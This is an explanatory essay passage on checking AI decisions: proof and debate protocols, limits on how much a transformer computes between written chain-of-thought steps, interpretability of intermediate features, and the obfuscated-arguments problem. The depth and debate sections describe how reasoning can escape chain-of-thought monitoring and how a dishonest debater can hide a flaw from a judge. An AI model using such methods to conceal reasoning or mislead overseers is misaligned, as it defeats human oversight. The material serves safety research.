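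The checker cannot read 2^50 gates in the time available, so the circuit must have a short description from which the checker can compute any gate's connections. A neural network's layout is regular enough for this, but its weights are not. We could treat the weights as inputs, but then the checker would have to read each of them at least once. Goldwasser and colleagues also allow the checker to process an irregular circuit in advance, but it can use the results for only one proof.

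Neural networks also use rounded numbers, while the original method needs exact arithmetic. Earlier proof systems for machine learning mostly dealt with this by verifying a version of the network with numbers scaled and rounded in a fixed way. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the method in which both the prover and the checker may round. The checker always accepts an honest prover whose answer is within one tolerance and usually rejects an answer outside a larger tolerance.

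The gap between the two tolerances can be very large. For 100 levels, 2^50 gates and a 1% chance of accepting a false answer, the formula from Das and colleagues makes the smaller tolerance about 2^95,000 times stricter than the larger one, if we ignore constants and the size of the gate values. Ordinary hardware stores numbers in 64 bits or fewer. The formula guarantees enough precision, but a practical system might manage with less.

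A person could not follow any of this directly, because the value of a polynomial at a random point has no meaning for the judgment. The person has to trust a program to do the checking. The program establishes that the prover ran a particular circuit correctly, for example that the bank's network did refuse this applicant.

### What the results assume

Cross-examination requires someone to write the full transcript. For 2^50 gates at one bit each, the transcript takes up about 140 terabytes, which is possible but expensive. The writer must also be unable to change a value after seeing where the opponent has pointed, just as the liar in the digit experiment had to commit to one digit. Goldwasser and colleagues say this seems difficult to guarantee over a network, which is one reason their own method doesn't rely on a stored proof.

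The judge must also know how the circuit is connected. Reading three values is enough only if the judge can tell which two gates feed the disputed gate and what that gate is supposed to do. The count of 53 bits excludes this information because Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that everyone already knows the circuit.

The opponent must be able to find the error. This is easy for a circuit of manageable size, because the opponent can run the circuit and compare the values. The PSPACE result, however, assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited power as an open problem. Irving and colleagues suggest using two copies of the same system so that neither debater is much stronger than the other, but this doesn't help if an argument has a flaw that neither copy can find.

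A judge's reading errors also help a dishonest debater. A judge who misreads the gate number checks the wrong line, which does no harm if every line is true, but if debater 0 has hidden one false line among 2^50, the judge checks a true line instead and misses the false one. A judge who reads each bit correctly 99% of the time reads all 50 bits of the gate number correctly only about 61% of the time.

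Finally, the judge must be able to check any single gate. This is trivial for logic gates. For a neural network, a line might be "0.37 × −1.2 = −0.444", which anyone with a calculator can confirm. But a person could confirm thousands of such lines without learning whether the bank was right to refuse the loan. Larger steps, such as "the applicant's income is unstable", would be easier to judge, but each would stand for many gates whose values nobody had written down.

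## How much computation a language model does between written steps

Language models already write larger steps of this kind. Before answering a hard question, most current models write out their working as text, called a chain of thought, and read it back as input while they continue. This transcript of a deep computation has gaps, because a large model does billions of operations for each word and writes down only the word. Anyone checking the transcript needs to know how long a line of reasoning could fit into one gap.

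Nearly all language models, including Llama, are transformers. In each layer, attention gives each token a weighted average of information from earlier tokens, and a small feedforward network then processes each token separately. Information can move to a higher layer or to a later token, but never to a lower layer. To use a result from the top layer in the first layer, the model has to write it as a token. Reasoning that does not go through a written token therefore passes through each layer at most once.

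### Why one pass through the layers is shallow

Threshold circuits of fixed depth can do everything a transformer does in one pass, provided the transformer has a fixed number of layers and limited precision (at most about log n bits per number for a text of n tokens). Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) credit this result to William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, among others, in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*.

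A layer multiplies pairs of numbers, adds long lists of numbers, and applies functions such as exponentials to single numbers. A threshold circuit can do the additions and multiplications in two or three levels. A function of one number with c·log n bits can be stored as a lookup table with n^c entries, which takes another two levels. The circuit can process all the tokens in parallel, so each layer takes a fixed number of levels, however long the text is. An 80-layer model takes 80 times as many, which is still a fixed number.

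If a problem needs more depth as its input grows, the model will therefore fail to solve it once the input is long enough. One likely example is deciding whether two points in a network are connected. Most theorists believe that threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size cannot do this, but nobody has proved it.

Written steps lift the depth limit because each new token enters at the bottom layer. An 80-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can carry a result through about 80,000 layers. Merrill and Sabharwal, Zhiyuan Li et al. (2024), and others proved that a transformer of fixed depth can run any polynomial-time algorithm if it may write polynomially many tokens. It can do this by evaluating a circuit gate by gate. The model writes the value of one gate per token, and attention fetches the earlier values that the next gate needs.

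Writing only a few tokens does not help, since that adds only a fixed number of levels. Taking a vote among many short chains of thought does not help either. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Let Me Think!* that the chains run in parallel and one more gate can count the votes, so the whole procedure is still a threshold circuit of fixed depth. If such circuits cannot solve the connection problem, a vote among polynomially many short chains is barely better than a coin toss.

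Mirtaheri and colleagues also study a simplified model in which each written step reveals the neighbours of one point. Suppose a network has two separate paths, each 100 links long, and the model must say which of two endpoints is on the same path as a given start. Ninety-nine written steps are always enough, but any method that takes 49 or fewer is right exactly half the time. When the researchers gave similar problems to current reasoning models, voting across several chains did not make up for each being too short.

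### One more layer, or a few written words

These limits on a single pass rest on unproven beliefs about threshold circuits. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit that needs no such assumption. In their task, the prompt contains L functions, written out as tables, and a query w. The model has to compute

i₁ = f₁(w₁), i₂ = f₂(w₂, i₁), …, i_L = f_L(w_L, i_(L−1)).

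Some tasks require a chain of L lookups, where each result shows where to look in the next table. For example, one table might give an employee's office and the next might give the landlord of each office. A transformer with L+1 layers can do such a task with a size that grows only as a power of log n, where n is the length of the prompt. With L layers, its size has to grow as a power of n, which is exponentially faster. However, a single-layer transformer can do the task at the smaller size if it writes down the L intermediate values.

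The proof depends on the rule that each token can receive information only from earlier tokens. The prompt lists the tables in reverse order of use, with the query at the end. The entry needed from the first table depends on later tokens, so the model cannot select it while processing that table, and the table is too long to pass on in full. Chen and colleagues treat each layer as a round of short messages from earlier tokens to later ones. After each round, they find a large set of alternative tables that all produce the same messages to the later tokens. After L rounds, the last token has received identical messages for tables that require different answers, so the model must get some of them wrong.

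If tokens could also attend to later tokens, about log L layers would be enough. Proving a similar lower bound for such models would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. The theorem therefore avoids the barrier to depth separations for ordinary networks only because tokens in a language model cannot attend to later ones.

The theorem does not apply to prompts of realistic length. It applies when H·d·p is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where H is the number of attention heads, d the size of each head, p the number of bits per number, n the prompt length in tokens and L the number of layers. For a two-layer model with one head of size 64 and 16-bit numbers, the prompt would need about 10^770 tokens. The theorem proves that an extra layer or a few written steps can replace an enormous increase in width, but it does not prove that any existing model has reached this limit.

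### How much a model has to write

Trained transformers struggle with parity on long inputs unless they write down a running total. The circuit limit doesn't explain this difficulty, because a threshold circuit can compute parity with one hidden layer.

Amiri and colleagues explain this using a simplified transformer in which each attention head attends only to the highest-scoring token. They proved that such a model must write a number of tokens at least proportional to the number of bits. This result is not obvious, because the choice of token can depend on the whole input. For example, one head can compute the AND of a million bits by checking for a zero, without the model writing anything.

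The proof adapts the method behind Håstad's switching lemma. It fixes a small share of the input bits so that each number inside the model depends on only a few of the remaining bits. Each written token then depends on only a few bits, and fixing those makes the token constant. If the model writes few enough tokens, the proof can make the whole text and the final answer constant while leaving most of the input bits free. Flipping any free bit still changes the parity, so the answer must be wrong for some inputs.

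The same method shows that finding the median of N numbers requires a chain of thought of length at least proportional to N, as does finding the middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers. A chain of thought of length about N log N is enough to do the multiplication, which is much shorter than the N² that the school method needs.

The text also has to contain real intermediate results. A model that can write only dots before its answer cannot compute parity with any polynomial number of them. If dots were enough, a reader would have no intermediate results to check.

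In experiments on strings of up to 500 bits, small transformers learned parity when they wrote the running total after every bit, every second bit or every third bit, but generally not when they left larger gaps. So in this case they could do about three steps between written results.

The lower bounds apply to the hardest inputs and assume attention to one token at a time. Attention in real models averages over many tokens, and Amiri and colleagues leave open whether this would allow much shorter texts that a model could also learn to use.

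### Questions answered without writing

Training can teach a model to do some steps in its layers instead of writing them out. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how much training this takes. They invented 500 people and 20 relations, such as "instructor", and trained the smallest GPT-2 model from scratch on every fact about them. They also trained it on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", which the model had to answer immediately. They then tested it on new combinations of the same facts.

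| Lookups in a question | Training questions needed | Share of all possible questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

With enough training examples, the model answered at least 94% of new questions correctly. With half as many, it correctly answered about 5% of the three-lookup questions and 6% of the four-lookup questions. Yao and colleagues tried only a few training set sizes, and only one for two-lookup questions, so the figures are approximate. The number of examples rises steeply because each extra lookup multiplies the number of possible questions by 20. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two lookups, 20,000 examples were enough even for four lookups.

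Training order also made a large difference. A model that learned two-lookup questions first, then three, then four, needed only 100,000 four-lookup questions instead of two million. A large developer could easily produce that many examples for a task it cared about, so the amount of data required does not reliably prevent unwritten reasoning.

To find out how the model did it, the researchers replaced its internal state at one layer with the state from another question that differed in a single intermediate person. Changing the first person in the chain mattered mostly at layer 1, changing the second mattered mostly at layers 2 and 3, and later people mattered at higher layers. The model was following the chain one lookup at a time as the computation moved up through the layers. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the internal state, could also identify all the intermediate people just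 before the answer.

They also proved that k lookups require at least k/(8pdH) layers if attention does not depend on which person the question is about. Here d is the width of the whole model, and p and H are again the bits per number and the number of heads. For a model with the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 and 16-bit numbers, this formula requires a second layer only after more than a million lookups. The evidence that each lookup uses up some depth therefore comes mostly from the experiment, which covers models of up to 770 million parameters on an artificial task with at most four lookups.

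### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a crude way to compare models, because designers disagree about what counts as a layer and some layers do more than others. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, therefore proposed a measure based on circuits. The opaque serial depth of a model is the length of the longest computation it can do without passing through something readable. They define it as follows:

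1. Draw everything the model does as one circuit. If it writes 1,000 tokens, the circuit contains 1,000 copies of the network, with the output of each copy feeding into the later ones.
2. Allow only simple gates. A gate can combine two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum, or it can apply a function to a single number.
3. Mark the values that a person can read, such as the prompt and every written token.
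4. For each readable value, find the shallowest circuit that computes it from other readable values. The opaque serial depth is the largest of these depths.

The number of gates in the step 4 circuit must be at most polynomial in the number of weights. Without this limit, a giant lookup table could replace a long calculation, which would then count as shallow.

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the depth of the network as its designers built it, which gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Their example network has one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons each, and one output. In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, for a depth of 2. In the second, each neuron multiplies four numbers by weights, adds them in pairs and applies ReLU, for a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The output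 does the same without the ReLU, for a depth of 3. The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

The true minimum depth can be much lower. If the weights are fixed, this network computes a piecewise linear function of a single number, and the rules allow any such function as one gate, so the example has a depth of 1 if the definition is taken literally.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, with each token treated as readable, they obtained these upper bounds at the longest text each model accepts:

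| Model | Counted by hand | Counted by software |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The software takes seconds instead of hours but misses some shortcuts. Text length has little effect on the count. For the 1B model, the count by hand is 4,370 + 8·log₂T for T tokens, so doubling the text adds 8.

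These figures are upper limits on what a model could do in one pass and do not measure what it does. A model may leave much of its depth unused, as the experiments on Llama's later layers suggest. The figures also depend on the rules for counting. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, allows a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values. With that rule and some further shortcuts, it gives a figure of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half the earlier figure for the same model.

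Much of the depth comes from simple arithmetic, so a depth in the thousands does not mean thousands of hidden reasoning steps. Adding 1,152 numbers in pairs takes 11 levels, and a transformer does several sums of about that size in every layer. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so a bound of 4,490 levels works out to about 170 per layer. If each lookup took one layer, roughly as in the GPT-2 experiment, the model could follow a chain of about 26 facts in one pass, though this is only a rough guide.

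The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an extreme case because it repeatedly rescales tables of 16 numbers, which adds 12,200 levels to the longest path. These operations have no learned weights and could hardly contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues regard the model's high score as a flaw in their measure.

### What counts as readable

The choice of readable values can matter far more than the choice of gates. Google's DiffusionGemma, for example, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps, rather than writing from left to right. Between steps, it passes on both the current tokens and a list of numbers for each position, which can blend several candidate words.

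*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compares DiffusionGemma with the matching Gemma 4 model, which writes one token at a time and has an opaque serial depth of at most 21,235. The bound for DiffusionGemma is 608,016 (28.6 times as high) if nobody can read the states between steps, and 23,571 (1.1 times as high) if those states are readable. The larger figure is for all 48 steps, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce that figure to about a third.

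To test whether the states are readable, the researchers removed most of the information from the extra numbers, keeping only the eight most likely tokens at each position or only those with a probability above 3%. Either way, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Most of the tokens above 3% matched the word that finally appeared at that position or nearby, or were similar to it. The lists of eight contained many tokens with no clear meaning, probably because one token often already had nearly all the probability and the other seven were arbitrary.

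This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma's intermediate states consist mostly of guesses at the final text. Engels and colleagues warn that this finding might not hold for models with a different design, or after much more training that rewards only correct answers.

Sheffield and colleagues classify the same model as having high depth. They propose a standard that depends on where a value comes from instead of whether anyone can understand it. A model's intermediate outputs count as readable if they meet three conditions:

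- The model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- Developers have not added new kinds of output, such as invented tokens or raw internal numbers.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

Training must also not adjust the outputs directly, as if they were another hidden layer. DiffusionGemma doesn't meet the standard because it passes extra numbers between steps, but a similar model that passed only tokens would.

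Anyone who knows a model's design and training plan can apply this standard before training starts, which helps a company decide what to build. However, a chain of thought counts as readable even if ordinary training later turns it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this drawback deliberately. They considered stricter tests, such as checking that the model works equally well after another system rewords its text, but nobody can run them on a model that does not yet exist. The test on DiffusionGemma, by contrast, has the advantage of examining what one trained model actually passes between steps.

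### Designs that reason in hidden states

For an ordinary transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula for the depth:

L · (4·log₂d + log₂S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the width and S is the length of the text, with both logarithms rounded up. With 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 6,880. Doubling the width adds only 320, so depth rises slowly as developers build larger models. No open-weight model they examined that writes a chain of thought exceeds 17,000. They estimate that, if past trends continue, the figure for leading models will double every three or four years.

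A change of design could raise it much faster:

| Design | Longest computation with nothing readable |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | One pass through the layers |
| Looped transformer, which repeats its layers k times per token | k passes |
| Hidden state fed back as the next input for T steps | T passes |
| Recurrent layers, which carry a hidden state along the text | Grows in proportion to the length of the text |
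| Hidden memory that the model keeps between conversations | No fixed limit |

Researchers at Meta tried a system called COCONUT, which feeds the model's final internal numbers, its hidden state, back into the model in place of a written token. If the 80-layer transformer above reasoned this way for 1,000 steps, its opaque serial depth would be about 6.9 million. Writing ordinary text alongside the hidden states would not lower the figure, because the long path through them would remain. Inventing new tokens with no human meaning also increases opaque serial depth, even though the model still outputs one token at a time.

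Mamba models are less worrying than they look, because they have only moderately more depth than a transformer by this measure. They carry a hidden state from token to token, but an equivalent parallel calculation gives the same output with less depth, and the measure uses the shallowest circuit.

For closed models, outsiders depend on what developers disclose. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of the computation in its current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This rules out very long hidden reasoning of the COCONUT kind, if OpenAI counts depth in a similar way. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's design, so the comparison does not give an absolute depth.

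Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra's chain of thought is substantially less useful for monitoring than those of OpenAI's earlier models, and that some reports suggest Astra is a looped transformer. They say the cause of the decline is unclear, but greater depth could be a significant part of it. If the models just before Astra were somewhat shallower than GPT-4, Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. At their past rate, open-weight models would take at least three years to increase in depth that much.

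## Whether a person can judge the intermediate results one by one

Opaque serial depth limits how much a model can compute between written results, but a person judging a decision also has to understand what those results mean. A loan officer can dispute "the applicant's income is unstable", but has no way to assess "unit 8,412 has the value 0.37". To judge a result like the second, the officer has to replace it with the earlier results it was computed from, and if those are also meaningless to a person, keep going back until they reach the raw inputs.

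The first and third views differ on this point. A transcript stays short because its steps can use earlier results, which works only if the judge accepts those results as meaningful claims. Otherwise the transcript turns back into a flat list, with the length the first view predicts.

### What a missing name costs

Suppose a transcript contains 30 definitions. The first uses some basic fact twice, and each later one uses the definition before it twice. With names, the definitions take 30 lines. If we replace every name with its definition, the second definition mentions the basic fact four times, the third eight times, and the last 2^30 = 1,073,741,824 times. Reading all the mentions in the last definition, at one a second for eight hours a day, would take 102 years.

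Parity shows that nesting, rather than the number of definitions, causes this growth. Without XOR, each step of a running total uses the previous total twice: "(old total AND NOT new bit) OR (new bit AND NOT old total)". After 30 steps, the unfolded formula mentions the first bit about a billion times. But if we combine 32 bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, the 31 definitions are nested only five deep. The unfolded formula then mentions each bit 32 times, or 1,024 mentions in all.

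A person also doesn't need a name for every result. If every tenth definition in the chain of 30 has a usable name, each named result expands into 1,024 mentions of the previous named one, so the whole chain takes 3,072 mentions instead of a billion. The length therefore depends mostly on the longest run of results that nobody can name.

Logicians found a more extreme version of this in mathematical proofs. A lemma is an intermediate result that is proved once and can then be used repeatedly. In the 1930s, Gerhard Gentzen showed that the lemmas can be removed from any proof in standard logic, a procedure called cut elimination. Every formula in the new proof is built from parts of the statement being proved, much as a flat rule uses only the raw inputs.

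In 1979, Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found statements that have short proofs with lemmas but enormously long proofs without them. The length without lemmas grows as a tower of powers, 2^(2^(2^…)), which gets taller as the original proof gets longer. A tower of five 2s has 19,729 digits. This growth requires lemmas that begin "for every x". A proof can apply such a lemma to many values of x, and without the lemma it has to repeat the argument for each value. For statements about a fixed number of bits, which are closer to a network's judgments, removing the lemmas lengthens the proof at most exponentially.

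Statman and Orevkov chose worst-case statements, so their results don't indicate how much an ordinary lemma shortens a proof. But they show that a proof can be unreadable even when every basic step is understandable.

### Concepts that an expert cannot hand over

Human experts already have this problem when they explain themselves to outsiders. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debates on physics questions between people who knew more physics than the judges. They concluded that experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. The expert's concepts make the argument shorter. The expert may also trust those concepts because of long experience, which is hard to turn into a chain of simpler claims.

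A trained network may have concepts that no human expert shares. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins and, they say, has an intuitive grasp of them far beyond any person's. If a decision rests on such a concept, a judge can learn the concept, trust it because of its track record, or unfold it into terms the judge already understands. Only unfolding lets the judge check the individual decision in those terms, but the unfolded version may be impossibly long.

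### How much of a network's work researchers can name

How often a person can judge a network's intermediate results one by one depends on how many of them match concepts that people have. Single neurons often don't, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the feedforward parts of a language model, which they describe in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), a report from the AI company Anthropic. The second network has many units, called features, but only a few are active at a time, which makes each one easier to interpret. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token.

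For a smaller 18-layer model, an imitation with 10 million features matched the original's next-token prediction on only 50% of test prompts. The test set excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher.

To explain one particular answer, they add correction terms that make the imitation match the original exactly on that prompt. They then draw an attribution graph, in which the nodes are active features, input tokens, possible outputs and the correction terms, and the connections show how strongly each node contributes to later ones. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so they keep only the most influential nodes. For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, they report how much of the graph survives:

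| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from nodes kept in the graph, rather than from correction terms or discarded nodes. A person could read 55 nodes in an afternoon, but 30% of the input to those nodes would remain unexplained.

The gaps add up along a chain of reasoning. Ameisen and colleagues also use a stricter score that counts only the influence they can trace through features all the way from the prompt to the answer. In one example graph, completeness was 0.80 but the stricter score was 0.61. The rest of the influence comes through correction terms, which have no inputs in the graph and no interpretation. When the researchers disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were correction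 terms, so the graph could not show why the model refused.

Neither score accounts for how the model chooses which earlier tokens to attend to. The graphs take that choice as given, though it is often the interesting part. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model answered "B" because a feature marks option B as the correct answer, but not how the model determined that 1945 was right.

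A feature's label can also be slightly wrong. For the sum 36 + 59, the researchers found separate paths for the last digit and for the rough size of the answer. One feature responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The researchers had first labelled it, based on examples of text that activated it, as a feature for sums ending in 5, which would also include 7 + 8. They could correct the label because they could test every pair of two-digit numbers. No such exhaustive test exists for a feature labelled "harmful request" or "unstable income".

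A name can also be too broad for any single feature. The researchers took 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and the features in larger sets were even more specific. The researchers therefore grouped related features by hand, which gives a reader fewer names to learn but probably loses information.

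The graphs can also be much shallower than the model. On a prompt that asks for the country whose capital is Copenhagen, the average path from input to output has 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer has its own set of features. One chain of seven Copenhagen features collapsed into features in the first layer. Several layers were apparently repeating the same signal, which fits the view that trained networks stay close to shallow ones. But Ameisen and colleagues warn that the original model may not compute its answer by the shorter route. When they changed a feature and compared the effects in the two models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged substantially over more layers.

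In November 2025, Leo Gao and co-authors at OpenAI tried to make a network's neurons easier to name by training small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then removed every part of the model that a simple task did not need. The remaining parts often included neurons that matched natural concepts. However, the sparse weights made the models less capable, and the team had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Llama 3.1 70B, by comparison, has about 70 billion weights.

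These accounts name enough of the intermediate steps to give a useful partial explanation, and they sometimes reveal a mechanism nobody expected. They don't yet let a person check every step. That doesn't show the missing steps can't be named, because better methods might find some of them.

### A million steps and a judge who is nearly always right

Suppose every line has a clear meaning and a judge gets only one line in a thousand wrong. In a list of a million true lines, the judge will wrongly reject about 1,000. If one line is false, the judge will almost certainly reject it too, but it will be hidden among the roughly 1,000 true lines rejected by mistake. A rule that accepts only lists with no rejected lines would reject practically every correct list, because the chance of a million correct judgments in a row is less than 10^−434.

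Asking more people helps if their mistakes are independent. With five judges for each line and a majority vote, we would expect one wrong verdict per hundred lists, though each list would require five million judgments. But people tend to be misled by the same confusing lines, and a majority vote doesn't correct a mistake that most of the judges make.

In a debate, the judge rules on only one line, so the chance of a mistake stays at one in a thousand however long the list is. This advantage depends on the opponent being able to find a false line and point to it.

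### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often prevent a person from judging the intermediate results one by one. The debater builds an argument that both sides know must contain an error, but neither knows where. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

In formal logic, a dishonest debater can defend a false claim F by picking a statement A that neither side can settle and that seems about 50% likely. The debater then claims both "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. Exactly one of these claims is false, depending on whether A is true. The debater splits each claim the same way, using new unsettled statements, and exactly one of the resulting four claims is false. After 20 rounds of splitting, only one of 1,048,576 claims is false. The opponent can only guess which one, and the claim they pick is almost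 certainly true, so the judge rules for the dishonest debater.

A similar trick uses the number RSA-2048, which has 617 digits. A fast test shows that it is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that it is prime, by arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. An opponent who could always tell which half was false could use this to factor the number, which nobody knows how to do. Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would fool a careful judge, because the honest side could explain that factoring is much harder than checking the test. But they could construct misleading arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and those did not stand out in the same way.

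Rejecting every long argument would not solve the problem, because honest arguments can be long too. One honest physics argument had reached about 30 claims before it was half written. The dishonest debater can respond that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, but that it is hard to find. The two sides then disagree only slightly about any single claim. In the physics arguments, the largest disagreement about a basic claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, and few people can judge a claim that precisely.

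The evidence comes from debates among a fairly small group, and the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. But the logical recipe needs only a supply of statements that neither side can settle. It also explains why unnamed concepts are so damaging in a debate. If a model reaches its answer through a concept that people lack, any argument they can follow may be long and unlike the model's own reasoning. The model may then be no better than its opponent at finding an error in that argument.

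This problem affects claims about the world, such as whether the applicant is likely to repay. It does not affect a debate about whether a known circuit gave a certain output, because the opponent can run the circuit.

### Making the prover bear the uncertainty

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that an argument fails if neither side can find its flaw. One system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true, but doesn't have to name the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The two repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge. When the prover is right about the direction of an error, it earns points in proportion to the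 error's size.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true part, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error will be about 0.01. The prover therefore gains almost nothing against an estimator that reports its uncertainty honestly.

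An honest prover with a long, correct argument faces the same estimates, so the method guarantees its success only if the argument is stable. A number ρ measures this stability. If each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance. Suppose the conclusion is that most studies of a drug show that it works, and two thirds of them do. Reversing that conclusion means overturning at least a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion instead requires all of 100 claims to be true, one error can reverse it, so ρ is 100.

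A correct argument can still lose if it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because stability is needed to reward good arguments but not to defeat bad ones. The definition of stability in their first preprint made the main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 version corrects the error.

They also prove that the estimator can defeat a dishonest prover with a circuit not too much larger than the prover's own. In practice, this depends on splitting claims into very few parts, because the size bound includes a factor of q·2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. That factor is 128 for two parts but more than 10 billion for ten. The bound also grows as arguments get deeper, because the reward that an honest prover can count on shrinks to 1/ρ^(d+1) after d levels. For ρ = 4 and ten levels, that is about one in four million, and the estimator has to be accurate enough to detect such a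 small reward.

### Checking sensitive arguments at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposed a simpler method for the same class of arguments. Alice splits her claim into smaller claims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them, measured by fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory that is equivalent to ρ. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities from the same calculation. The process repeats on that claim, and at the end a person judges a single question.

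For example, suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption, and that the assumption is justified if most papers support it. If her conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, so Bob can check one of the 66 at random and find an error more than a quarter of the time, even if he has no idea which papers are bad. But if Alice claims that only 50 of the 99 support the assumption, Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive, because a single bad paper would reverse the conclusion.

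The probability of following an error down through d levels is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is one in 1,024, so about 3,100 runs would catch a false claim 95% of the time. Checking every basic claim would mean judging 99^5, or about 9.5 billion. The guarantee also holds for each individual claim, while the earlier method works only on average over many claims. Neither debater needs to know the other's strategy.

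Li and colleagues prove that no method can do much better if it treats the human judge as an oracle, only asking questions and receiving answers. Any such method needs a number of questions at least proportional to ρ^d. When a conclusion requires every basic claim to be true, ρ^d is the number of basic claims, so random checking saves nothing. This is the case for ordinary step-by-step deduction and for parity, where any wrong bit changes the answer. Random checking suits conclusions that rest on plenty of independent evidence, as a bank's decision about a clearly unsuitable applicant might.

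Proofs with a single prover and no opponent can sometimes get past such limits by using the internal structure of the computation they check. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgment, because it would require reading the "code" that a person runs.

The theorem also assumes that the oracle is never wrong. A judge who errs once in a thousand questions would reject a true claim in about 0.1% of runs. In the example with five levels, a false claim would lead to rejection in as few as 0.2% of runs. Mistaken rejections would then be comparable in number to correct ones, and telling a true claim from a false one would take many more runs or several independent judges for each question. Allowing more sensitive arguments or more levels would make true and false claims even harder to tell apart.

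### An experiment with and without names

These protocols start from claims that a person can understand, so they leave open how many of a network's judgments come in that form. An experiment could measure this by explaining the same learned judgment in three ways:

1. A flat list of rules that mention only the raw facts.
2. A transcript that uses named concepts, such as "unstable income", and defines each one once.
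3. The same transcript with each name replaced by a number, such as "result 17".

All three should agree with the network on the same share of new cases, since a short explanation is easy to write if it doesn't have to be accurate. The researchers would plant one false step in half of the explanations. Judges would say whether each explanation is sound and whether the decision was right, without knowing how many explanations contain errors. The researchers would compare the length of the explanations, the time the judges took and how often the judges were correct.

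If the flat lists are about as short as the transcripts, the network's judgments are close to shallow ones. If the flat lists are much longer and judges do well with both kinds of transcript, reusing results matters more than understanding them. If judges instead do well only with the named version, a transcript is useful only as far as its results have names. If the researchers cannot match the network's decisions without adding many steps that nobody can name, they could unfold those steps to see how much of the exponential increase in length returns.

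The judgments should range from one to six levels of concepts, because researchers cannot tell exponential growth from a fixed increase in length with a single comparison. If each level uses the one below twice, unfolding six levels multiplies the length by 64, which is large enough to measure but small enough for people to read the result. The researchers could train some networks on rules they wrote themselves, so that they know the right concepts, and others on real decisions, where they would have to find the concepts.

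Another group of judges should receive transcripts in which the steps have plausible but wrong names. If they accept these transcripts as readily as correctly named ones, the familiar words make the steps look convincing without helping anyone check them.
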